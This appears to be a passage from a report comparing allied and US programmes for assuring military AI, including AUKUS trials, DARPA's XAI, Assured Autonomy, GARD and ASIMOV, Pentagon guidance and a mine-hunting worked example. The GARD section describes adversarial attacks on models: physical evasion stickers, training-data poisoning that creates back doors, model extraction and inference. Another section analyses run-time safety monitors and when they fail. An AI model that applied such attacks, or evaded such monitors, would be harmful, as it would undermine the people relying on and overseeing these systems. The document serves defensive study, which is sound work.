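The British part of the toolbox included model cards, which briefly describe each model's strengths and weaknesses to help a commander choose between models. The cards need updating whenever a model changes. If the team retrains a detector without revising its card, for example, the commander will read that the detector finds 95 per cent of tanks when it now finds 88 per cent.

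Teams can publish figures about retraining without naming targets. In a paper on a fielded system outside these trials, Chen, an engineer at the drone maker General Atomics, and co-authors report that automating retraining cut the running time by 75 per cent and raised the model's accuracy by 10 per cent.

### Robot vehicles under electronic attack

The next AUKUS trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), aimed to make machines fail. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area, according to Savage (2024) in the defence publication Janes. Britain and the United States supplied ground vehicles, including the six-wheeled Viking, which can carry 750 kilograms. Some vehicles stood in for robotic missile launchers, but none carried weapons.

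Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with positioning and timing signals such as GPS. The trial tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to the network, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). Australia had not supplied the vehicles, so its scientists had less reason to go easy on them than a manufacturer's own testers would have.

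This robotic vehicle trial looks like the best designed of the AUKUS trials, and it addresses a question that BAE's account of its uncrewed troop carriers left open. But Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* gives no results, saying only that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route. The US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) gives no results either.

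An evaluation could have sent each vehicle along the same route 40 times, with the jammer on for half the runs in random order. If 19 of 20 undisturbed runs finished and 12 of 20 jammed ones did, the attack would have lowered the completion rate by 35 percentage points. The testers would also need to record how the vehicles failed, because one that stops when it loses its position is inconvenient, while one that follows false signals may drive into a ditch as the operator's map shows it on course. The mine-hunting boat's map was similarly misleading, since it looked as neat in silt as in clear water.

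Governments have good reason to hide which attack worked, since an enemy would copy it. That doesn't justify hiding the number of runs, how the scientists chose them, or whether engineers fixed what they found and tested the vehicles again. Without this information, the public knows that the allies looked for weaknesses but not whether the vehicles became more reliable.

### Later trials

AUKUS defence ministers said in December 2023 that they would bring this technology into national programmes in 2024. By that December, British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, to help find submarines, according to Dstl (2023).

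In February and March 2024, according to Janes, the three countries took drones to Project Convergence, a US Army-led exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says the drones let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The strikes were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024).

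Neither account includes the number of targets the models found or how long the operator had to check each one. Dstl says that the partners ensure "context-appropriate meaningful human control", which combines the British term with NATO's, but a measurement of the operator's time would have been more informative. In August 2024, eight months after the ministers' announcement, Dstl wrote that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", so it evidently did not yet consider the technology proven.

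The three countries returned to sea trials later in 2024 with Maritime Big Play. More than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast, according to EX2's *Defence tests autonomous capabilities during EX AUKUS Maritime Big Play*. Breaking Defense reported that the partners tried several command systems so that they could eventually build a common one from the best parts of each. A prototype station had already directed vehicles from several nations at the same bay in 2018, but the allies still had no shared system for daily use.

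### Whose evidence an ally accepts

At Upavon and Project Convergence, engineers from the three countries trained and tested models side by side, so they could watch the tests themselves and did not have to rely on reports from abroad. This works for a trial with 70 people on one airfield, but it would not help an Australian ship that receives an American model if nobody aboard saw it tested.

The American patrol aircraft come closer to that situation, because someone in the United States had to decide that British algorithms were good enough to run on them. Dstl does not say what tests the Americans asked for, or whether they accepted British results or repeated the work themselves. Details of that decision would be better evidence of trust between allies than any of the demonstrations.

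Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said after Project Convergence that the partners were "no longer just training AI and autonomous systems based solely on US operational data", according to the Australian Department of Defence. Training on more varied images should make a detector more reliable in more places.

Secrecy limits how far joint trials can go. Britain's MAPLE demonstrator could hold nothing above "official-sensitive", a marking well below secret, so it could not have used secret information about an enemy's boats or sensors. A model file can also reveal secrets, because an ally who has it can test which vehicles it recognises.

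Export law is another barrier because American rules cover software and technical data for weapons as well as the weapons themselves. In September 2024 the United States began to exempt many transfers to approved organisations in Australia and Britain, but it kept a list of excluded technologies. Even when an exemption makes it lawful to send a model, the receiving country still has to decide whether the model is safe to use.

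The standards in the accounts of these trials mostly concern connecting systems. MAPLE, for example, uses a NATO standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft. The British-American agreement of 2020 included research on testing, verification and validation, but no official account of the 2018 to 2024 trials describes a common standard for assurance. Each country would therefore judge a shared model under its own rules. For a British project after November 2024, those rules would include retesting existing behaviour after every update.

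Allies could start with something smaller than a standard, such as a test record kept with every model file. The record would give the model's version, the source of the pictures, the results for each target on each aircraft, and who ran the tests, so an ally could tell whether the tests covered its own conditions.

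## The US programmes

The public accounts of the AUKUS trials contain few measurements. The United States, mainly through DARPA, has also funded research meant to produce them. Four of its programmes deal with when people can rely on a learned model.

| Programme | Question | Dates | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | Can a model explain itself well enough for users to know when to rely on it? | 2017 to 2021 | User studies; an open-source toolkit |
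| Assured Autonomy | Can engineers vouch for a machine that learns, before and during use? | Announced 2017; first phase finished by January 2020 | Run-time monitors; verification tools |
| GARD | Can a model withstand inputs designed to fool it? | 2019 to about 2024 | A public test bed; defences |
| ASIMOV | Can anyone measure whether an autonomous weapon follows ethical norms? | Contracts from late 2024 | No published scores so far |

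### How DARPA runs a programme

After a programme manager publishes a call for proposals, several teams win contracts to pursue the same goal by different methods. For the Explainable AI programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) described the test problems, evaluation and milestones to bidders nine months before work began. The programme's first phase lasted 18 months and its second lasted 30.

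The US programmes require research teams to report numerical results, which an independent evaluator is supposed to check. The Naval Research Laboratory, a government body with no competing method of its own, evaluated the Explainable AI programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two sets of measures. One compared each model's accuracy with that of the best models that could not produce explanations. The other covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their success at the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

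Evaluation in the first phase was loose. The laboratory supplied a template, but each of the 11 development teams chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment. One team used an Atari game and another used questions about photographs, so nobody could rank the methods from those results. Assured Autonomy also relied on industry for evaluation. Boeing led one of its evaluation teams, and one of the demonstrations used a Boeing taxiing system.

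### Explainable AI

DARPA wanted users to understand a model's strengths and weaknesses and predict what it would do next. Gunning and Aha describe three technical strategies. Developers could change a neural network so that its internal features meant something to people, use a model with a readable structure, or treat the model as a black box and experiment on it to build a simpler model that imitated its behaviour. For the mine classifier, the last strategy might produce the rule "usually labels an object a mine when its shadow is sharp".

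An Oregon State University team tested explanations of an AI program's choices on 124 people who were not AI specialists. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple game in which a learned program controlled a tank and chose which quarter of the map to attack. Participants predicted each of 14 choices and then saw what the program did. One group got no explanation, a second saw a map of the areas the program attended to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected, and a fourth saw both the map and the bars.

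Only the group with both explanations described the program's reasoning significantly better than the group with none. Predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

The team concluded that people needed a procedure as well as an explanation. It adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s, so that users wrote down what the program should do before seeing what it did, and then explained the difference. In a later experiment, all participants received the same explanations, but only some used the review. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 reports of faulty reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others, and found significantly more of the program's ten known flaws. A larger share of their reports were also correct.

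This is one of the most useful results from the US programmes, because the review is a matter of training and costs little. The result isn't evidence that the explanations themselves helped, since both groups had them. The participants were also players looking for flaws at their own pace, whereas an operator watching four drones has no time to write down predictions.

The Charles River Analytics team, which included two universities, found the more basic problem that its program had no reasoning to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to play the Atari game Amidar, where it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The team could not get sensible explanations of its moves, and its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited. The program had memorised good moves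 for familiar situations. Training on more varied situations helped, but even after 10,000 variants of another game, the better of two algorithms coped with only 90 per cent of new ones.

For their final study, Druce and colleagues gave players ten marines in the strategy game StarCraft II and let them hand control of half to a program. The researchers had built the program to fail in about a third of attacks. In one case, the marines stopped shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. After about an hour with the explanations, players got better at choosing when to use the program, and some lured enemies away from that corner. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

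The planted failures followed exact rules that an explanation can state in a sentence. The mine classifier gets gradually worse as silt thickens, so no exact rule describes its failures. Some players also rejected correct explanations because they thought a human would never fail that way, and others gave up on the program after a few mistakes.

The programme's software has outlasted it. Kitware, a contractor, turned some of the work into an open-source toolkit, and in November 2024 announced a further US$2.2 million to develop it and a companion robustness toolkit for the Pentagon's AI test software (Kitware, 2024). Hu, Tunison and colleagues explain in *Xaitk-Saliency* that part of the toolkit produces saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced a label. Oregon State's experiment found no significant gain in understanding from such maps alone, but they may still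 help a test engineer, who has time to check hundreds of them for a pattern.

Research outside the programme gives more reason for caution. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) tested people working with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, also lists over-trust as a danger.

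The field has since moved in two directions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for a new paradigm, while *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) continues Oregon State's line of research with a planned experiment in Minecraft. The AI's perception or actions would sometimes go wrong at random, and the researchers would test whether its human partner could work out why.

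### Assured Autonomy

When DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme, its briefing for bidders described existing safety cases as suitable only for systems that do not learn and that work in well-understood surroundings. The programme proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional safety case at the design stage, then keep monitoring and updating it while the machine worked and its environment changed. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts the research institute's share of the funding at US$2.02 million.

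One demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi, which steers an aircraft on the ground. According to Assured Autonomy, the programme's website, the team tested a run-time monitor by giving a learned component a simulated defect, and the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. Dstl later recommended this kind of simple, checkable safeguard. The website's summary does not give the number of runs or interventions.

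Such a monitor is more useful if it doesn't fail at the same moments as the model. Suppose the model makes a dangerous steering error once in 1,000 trips and the monitor catches 99 per cent of errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 trips. But if a tenth of the model's errors happen in glare that also blinds the monitor, one gets through about once in 9,200 trips, nearly 11 times as often. A monitor that reads a different sensor may therefore be more useful than a more capable one that shares the model's camera.

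After 18 months, DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress" on aircraft, ground and underwater platforms. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox for researchers and a competition for software that proves properties of neural networks among the programme's lasting products. A competition tests all the software on the same networks, so its results are easier to compare than those of the 11 Explainable AI teams.

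A separate DARPA programme, Learning Introspective Control, has published figures on a related problem, how a vehicle copes when something breaks. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested its control software on uncrewed boats facing component failures and bad conditions. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports these results:

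| Control | Time in the safe operating zone | Recovery time compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% shorter |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% shorter |

Time outside the safe zone fell from 37 per cent under manual control to 6 per cent. This comparison is much better evidence than a demonstration, but the developer took part in the test, and the result covers boat handling and does not show whether a boat can recognise a mine.

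### GARD

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme addressed inputs that an enemy designs to deceive AI systems. When it launched the programme, DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks known in advance. As an example of deception, it described a stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

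The figures for that kind of attack come from an experiment before GARD, published in 2018 by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier classified it as the sign they had chosen in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Voting over several frames can help a pedestrian detector, but it would make this result worse. Even if errors were independent from frame to frame, the correct label would win a majority of five frames only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a single frame.

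GARD's teams worked on defences and on a common way to test them. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a public test bed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario. It uses a software library that covers four kinds of attack, which would look like this for the mine classifier:

- **Evasion:** the enemy shapes or paints a mine so that the classifier calls it a rock.
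- **Poisoning:** someone slips altered pictures into the training data, which could create the back door that de Marchi and colleagues feared.
- **Extraction:** someone sends the model many pictures and copies it from its answers.
- **Inference:** someone uses the model's answers to learn which pictures developers trained it on.

A shared test bed makes it harder for a team to report a good score by choosing a weak attack. It cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, which was DARPA's original complaint. Passing Armory's tests also does not prove that a defence will withstand every perturbation within a distance ε.

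Intel and Georgia Tech led one team, on a four-year contract that Intel (2020) valued only as "multimillion-dollar". In 2024, when the programme was due to wind down, DARPA's Matt Turek told reporters that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). The office can adapt the tools to military uses, but official accounts of the handover give no figure for how much harder the defences made it to fool a military model.

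### ASIMOV

Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, the newest of the four programmes, aims to give testers measures of how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. DARPA (2024) emphasised that the programme builds no weapons and that an advisory group on ethics, law and society would guide it.

Seven organisations won contracts, including Lockheed Martin and Australia's University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025). CoVar, another of the seven, received US$8 million. The teams are building software that generates many versions of a scenario. Duality AI (2025) announced in May that it would supply simulations to CoVar and Kitware.

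Generated scenarios help because a test can require far more scenarios than anyone could stage on a range. A test of an armed drone, for example, might vary six factors, such as the number of civilians nearby, the image quality and the urgency of the threat. With five levels of each, that makes 15,625 scenarios.

Scoring the drone's answers is much harder. If 60 of 100 experienced officers would hold fire in a scenario and 40 would strike, a drone that holds fire agrees with the majority, but that doesn't make the other 40 unethical. Australia's Tyche programme had the same problem with its trolley experiments. A benchmark could score only scenarios on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to spare a soldier who has surrendered, but it would then leave out the difficult ones.

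When DARPA announced the ASIMOV contracts, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." As of October 2026, no scores for any system appear to be public, so ASIMOV is still research and can't yet support a claim about any weapon.

### The Pentagon's own guidance

DARPA's programmes focus mostly on what a model can do. The Pentagon's guidance covers the people who buy, test and command a system, so the United States also has a socio-technical strand.

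In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 principle of reliability has almost the same wording as the American one.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, turned the principles into questions for its contractors in November 2021. Its worksheets cover planning, development and deployment. Before building anything, a team has to define the task, choose a measure of success and a baseline for comparison, and name the person who will be responsible for the system. It also has to plan how to return to the previous method if the AI fails. For the mine-hunting boat, the baseline would be the divers' own record.

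The Chief Digital and AI Office combined this and other guidance in its Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023, a web-based set of assessments and tools that a project can use from first idea to retirement. Its use was voluntary. Like the Australian checklist and risk matrix, it helps a team record its concerns and actions, and it has the same weakness if nobody outside the team reads the answers.

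Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, has more force. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and developers must retest a weapon after changing its software. The directive exempts some supervised defences against fast or massed attacks from the senior review, so officials might never review a system like the one at the hypothetical air base, whose operator had three seconds for each drone. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in an urgent case.

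### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The office followed DARPA's research programme on learned systems and summarised it for testers in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, from 94 staff, not counting contractors, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

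Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than US$300 million a year. It did not end operational testing, because the armed services also run their own tests. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes. The two sides disagree about whether the services will find faults in their own purchases. The number of problems that DOT&E reports each year would help to settle that question only if the office still has enough people to look for them.

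In January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department, by then also called the Department of War. He wanted the department to become an "AI-first" force and to put new commercial models into use within about a month of their release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not quite do what people intend. The strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model, without extra limits from the supplier.

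Supporters of this approach say that rivals will not wait, that the law of war and department policy already limit what forces may do, and that elected governments should decide how to use a lawful product. The clearest opposition came from a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 it refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

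Both sides of that dispute made claims about evidence. If Anthropic was right about reliability, the directive's testing requirements should keep such a weapon out of service, provided testers have enough time and staff. A 30-day target leaves little time for testing, though that matters less for an office assistant than for a weapon.

Directive 3000.09 was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI published wording from its contract with the department that cited the 2023 version. Its status since then is less certain. The toolkit's status is harder to determine because the department could stop using it without withdrawing it. A project manager under pressure to field a new model within a month could leave the toolkit's worksheets blank without breaking a rule.

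## How the allied and US programmes differ

The Pentagon's worksheets are similar in content to the Australian ethics checklist. The research programmes differ more than this guidance does, in what they cost, who chose the problem and what they left for others to use.

### Ten cases side by side

| Case | Money and term | Who sets the question | Output | How success is judged | What is public | Who uses it |
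|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian centre | A$50m federal grant, 2018–24, matched by Queensland | Lead firms and Defence, with the board's approval | Prototypes, code of practice | Demonstration | Project descriptions, few test results | Defence and the firms |
| Australian ethics method | No separate figure; workshop in 2019 | DSTG, the centre and workshop participants | Method | Completed forms | The method and two trials | Athena AI's team |
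| Australian approvals | No separate figure; continuing | Regulators | Rules, exemptions | Permission to operate | Rules, few decisions | Builders and operators |
| York's AMLAS | £12m for the whole programme, 2018–23 | University researchers | Method | A safety case that convinces a reviewer | The method and SMIRK's case | Engineers such as SMIRK's team |
| Dstl guide and ministry rules | No separate figure; since 2021 | The ministry | Guidance, rules | Judgement of whoever owns the risk | Main rules, no risk toolkit | British defence projects |
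| UK human-machine teaming | £3m and £1.7m for two phases of Intelligent Ship | Dstl and the ministry | Concepts, test bed, SAPIENT standard | Simulator trials, working connections | The standard, no trial scores | Counter-drone forces |
| NATO human control | Members pay their own staff; about four years for HFM-330 | At least four nations | Reports, draft requirements | A finished report | Main report | National researchers |
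| NATO robustness | Members pay their own staff; up to three years | At least four nations | Surveys, frameworks | A finished report | Few measurements | No documented user |
| Joint trials | No published figure; 2018–24 | The participating governments | Demonstrations, shared models | Completed missions | Head counts, some scores from 2018 | Trial teams, US patrol aircraft |
| US programmes | About US$16m to US$26m a year for each of two programmes, 2018–20 | DARPA programme managers | Code, test beds, experiments | Numerical results | Code, papers, budgets | Researchers, Pentagon AI office |

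Few of the funding figures are comparable. The closest are in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which lists US$18.8 million for Explainable AI and US$17.5 million for Assured Autonomy in the 2019 budget year. The Australian centre's federal grant was about A$8 million a year, or roughly US$5.6 million at the then-current exchange rate. Each American programme therefore had at least three times the centre's yearly grant to spend on a single research problem. The centre also had money from Queensland and its partners, but it spent much of its funding on building vehicles, and its accounts don't give a separate budget for assurance.

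DARPA's funding requests for individual programmes can also change sharply from year to year. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the agency requested US$10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025. ASIMOV's request rose from US$5 million to US$22 million in a year, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024).

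DARPA gives its programme managers wide freedom to back risky ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Australia gave firms a large role in its Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems from the beginning. The minister had named BAE Systems, Thales and Lockheed Martin as leaders of the first three projects before he announced the centre's members, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*.

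DARPA's plans for Explainable AI contain no target figures, despite the agency's reputation for measurement. The performance metrics heading in its 2019 budget document refers readers back to the programme plans. One aim for 2020 was to "show increased ability to predict" how well explanations would work. The research teams later published figures in their papers. The plans did make the evaluation stricter, because developers had chosen the early test problems and the government was to choose the later ones.

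These arrangements largely explain the main difference, which is that American research leans towards algorithmic assurance and allied guidance towards socio-technical assurance. Research agencies and approving authorities have different jobs. DARPA can pay for an answer to a technical question that no single project has to settle, such as whether anyone can prove that a label is stable, and researchers answer it with software and numbers. A ministry or regulator has to decide whether a particular boat may go to sea with its crew, and defend the decision afterwards, so it has to consider the crew. The United States has approving authorities too, and Directive 3000.09 resembles the British rules much more than it resembles a DARPA programme.

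The allied and US programmes still differ when only their research is compared. None of the allied programmes produced anything like GARD's Armory, where many teams can test their defences against the same attacks. Australia's centre mostly funded prototypes, and NATO's groups pooled what their members already had.

### One mine-hunter, four assessments

Suppose a navy wants to know whether its mine-hunting boat can clear mines from a port approach that runs from a bay with clear water into a silty estuary. An operator reviews the picture of every object the boat's classifier labels "mine" and confirms or dismisses the label. The operator also sees any object labelled "rock" if the classifier is unsure. Objects the classifier labels "rock" with high confidence go straight onto the chart.

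In the bay, the classifier recognises 98 of every 100 mines and confidently calls the other two rocks. In the estuary it recognises 70 and calls 30 rocks, and it is unsure about only six of those. An operator with enough time wrongly dismisses one real mine in 100, and a rushed operator dismisses ten. Of every 100 mines, the number that reach the chart as mines is:

| | Operator has time | Operator is rushed |
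|---|---|---|
| Clear bay | 97 | 88 |
| Estuary | 75 | 68 |

The navy therefore misses at least 20 of every 100 mines because of silt, and seven to nine because of rushing. Even a perfect operator could chart only 76 of every 100 mines in the estuary, because the other 24 never appear on the screen.

A **DARPA-style robustness bound** starts with 500 clear-water pictures of mines, of which the classifier labels 490 correctly. An attack program finds small changes that flip 25 of those correct labels, and a proof program shows that 450 cannot be flipped by any change within the chosen distance. Robust accuracy is therefore between 90 and 93 per cent. The navy learns that an enemy who can reproduce those changes on a real casing could hide at least one mine in 20 from the classifier, a weakness the other three assessments would probably miss.

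But no operator took part in the test, so the result would be the same whether a crew charts 97 mines or 88. The result also doesn't apply to the estuary, where silt changes the pictures far more than the test allows. For that problem, DARPA's 2020 plans for Assured Autonomy included monitors to detect when the surroundings no longer match the training data, and one of these could stop the boat at the river mouth.

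With an AMLAS safety case, the outcome depends on the operating context that the engineers write down at the start. If they include the estuary, they have to collect pictures of silt, and independent verifiers find that the classifier misses 60 of 200 mines there. The navy then knows the size of the problem and can fit a sensor that stops the boat in cloudy water. If the engineers write "clear coastal water", their safety case can be sound, but a harbour commander who hasn't read it can still send the boat upriver.

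The engineers also have to assume how reliable the operator is to decide how much of the work the classifier must do. They might write that operators dismiss one real mine in 100. That figure is wrong for a busy shift, but anyone who has worked one can see it and challenge it.

The problems recorded in the Australian risk matrix depend on who attends the meeting. A diver might mention silt, and a sonar operator might point out how many images arrive at once. Each problem gets a row with a "high" rating, an owner and a deadline. Others might raise problems that a test of the model would not find. A lawyer might add that nobody has decided which officer may declare the channel open, and someone from procurement might know that the classifier's overseas maker takes six weeks to retrain it.

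The matrix doesn't record how many missed mines each problem causes. Silt and rushing are both rated "high", so a team with money for one repair may choose a better screen for the operator because it's cheaper. If no diver comes to the meeting, silt may be left out of the matrix.

In a NATO human-control assessment, the assessors time the operator who checks the boat's pictures. Trained operators finish 95 per cent of their checks within 45 seconds, but at the busiest moments three pictures arrive each minute, which leaves only 20 seconds for each. The boat fails, so the navy slows it down until the operator has at least 45 seconds for each picture, and the number of mines charted in the bay rises from 88 to 97.

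Assessors could also use the definition of human agency in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that European researchers wrote with 49 specialists. Under this definition, people must be able to understand and foresee what a system will do in its context, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. A rushed operator can't decide in time, and in the estuary even a rested one can't foresee the boat's mistakes, because its confidence stays high. Assessors will discover this only if they run the simulator with estuary pictures. If they accept the maker's figure of 98 per cent and test in clear water, the boat will pass and then chart only 75 of every 100 mines in the estuary.

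A simpler test would expose both faults. The navy could lay 150 dummy mines in the bay and 150 in the estuary, then have an ordinary crew work a normal shift in each. A crew with enough time would miss four or five in the bay and about 37 in the estuary. A rushed crew would miss about 18 in the bay and 47 in the estuary. This test covers the whole arrangement and still produces a number. It wouldn't show which part to repair or how an enemy might disguise a mine, and few navies could repeat it after each software update.

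### The case for testing the algorithm

Anyone who tests the same model file on the same pictures will get nearly the same score, so a British and an American officer can agree on the result even if neither trusts the supplier. A supplier can hire a good writer to produce a convincing safety case, but it is much harder to fake a pass on pictures that the developers have never seen.

Tests of a model are also easy to repeat. Suppliers retrain models often, and the Pentagon wants new commercial ones in use within about a month of release. Engineers can rerun a test on a million pictures overnight, whereas arranging a trained crew and a stretch of seabed for a trial may take weeks.

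Without agreed measures, buyers rely on weaker signs of quality. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) examines technology readiness levels, the scale defence buyers use to rate a product's maturity. A model can reach level 7, meaning a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper also quotes a US national security commission's complaint that agencies "lack common metrics to assess trustworthiness".

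This case assumes that the buyer, rather than the supplier, chooses the test. It also assumes that the test measures the property that matters, which it didn't for the boat in the estuary.

### The case for assessing the whole arrangement

Accidents and unlawful harm can happen even when every component works. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe an imagined urban base that is repeatedly attacked with car bombs. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that stop a vehicle inside a marked zone once a guard gives the order. Because the base is cramped, its own staff sometimes have to walk through the zone. The guns could identify the right car, fire as ordered and still kill a bystander. The commander who approved the guns and whoever drew the zone are among the people who could have prevented that death.

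Two real cases support this. American forces had the coordinates of the hospital they attacked in Afghanistan in 2015, so it isn't obvious that a more accurate image classifier would have prevented the attack. The fire that destroyed the Nimrod started with a fuel leak, but the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed a danger they could have identified.

Heijnen and colleagues build on two conditions for human control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. "Tracing" requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. The mine-hunting boat could meet the tracing condition because an officer signed the order to enter the estuary. It fails the tracking condition because it doesn't react to the growing risk to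 ships, which is a very good reason to stop. A record of who was responsible would not reveal this failure, so tracking has to be tested by checking what the machine does.

The weakness of the socio-technical view is that its methods tend to be used only once. Heijnen and colleagues want continuous feedback between governance, design, development and operation, but say that the committees and debates on governance are often one-off exercises. A ministry that holds only one workshop, at the start of a project, is not following the socio-technical approach in practice.

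### What evidence would favour either view

The two views differ on whether testing the parts separately predicts how they work together. In the clear bay, the classifier passes 98 of every 100 mines to the operator, and the rushed operator confirms 90 per cent of those, so separate tests predict that 88 will be charted. If several crews in several places chart about 88, the navy can test models and operators separately, which is cheaper.

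If they chart only 75, the separate tests have missed an effect of the person and machine working together. For instance, operators might stop looking closely after the classifier has been right all week. With 150 dummies, chance would usually move the result by no more than about five points either way, so a trial of that size could distinguish 75 from 88.

US-funded research produced some of the best existing evidence for the socio-technical view. In Oregon State's work on the after-action review, changing only the procedure helped people find more of a program's flaws. The experiment that found explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answers also supports this view, because testing the model alone would not have shown this effect.

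SMIRK gives the best support for measurement, because only a count of missed detections for each human figure revealed the problem with the road worker.

Accident records would be stronger evidence than any of these if investigators noted whether a better model or a better procedure would have prevented each accident. No defence ministry discussed here appears to publish such records for autonomous systems.

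Engineers also lack a good way to compare assurance techniques. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of consistent descriptions and proposes a "field guide" to the techniques. A buyer would start from a credential that lists the properties a system needs and the confidence required in each, then look up which techniques can provide that confidence. For the boat, one entry might be "finds 98 per cent of mines at four metres' visibility" and another "95 per cent of operator checks finish in time". Before paying for a robustness bound, the buyer could see from the second entry that it would not be sufficient evidence.

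### Both strands on both sides

These documents would be hard to sort by country from their content alone. The programme purposes stated in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* include helping future soldiers to "appropriately trust" machine partners, which is the same goal as calibrated trust. Gunning made a psychological model of explanation one of the programme's two technical areas, alongside the learning software.

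DARPA's 2019 budget document also describes Assured Autonomy, which was to build tools that generate assurance cases automatically from a system's design. DARPA requested US$16.9 million for 2020 for a separate programme, Human-Machine Symbiosis. One of its aims was to select human-machine teams that do better than teams chosen on individual performance alone. That aim would have interested participants in NATO's Berlin workshop who wanted to certify teams.

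More recent American work has focused more on whole systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Defense Department, requires a plan for maintaining assurance throughout a system's life, much as the British rules require monitoring and retesting. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* calls for red teams, which play the attacker, to assess AI-enabled ground and air systems under operational conditions.

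The allies do a lot of measurement. AMLAS requires numerical targets and unseen test data, Dstl wants tests on the hardware that will go to sea, and several NATO groups study robustness.

The allied and US programmes still differ in emphasis. DARPA (2026) set out the next American research challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies. The national plan behind it calls for work on interpretability, control systems and resistance to attack, which mostly concern the models and the software around them.

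### Who influenced whom

Similar ideas in allied and US programmes don't prove that one influenced the other, so this section includes only documented links.

| Link | Direction | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Devitt led the Australian ethics method and joined NATO's HFM-330 | Australia to NATO | Shared person |
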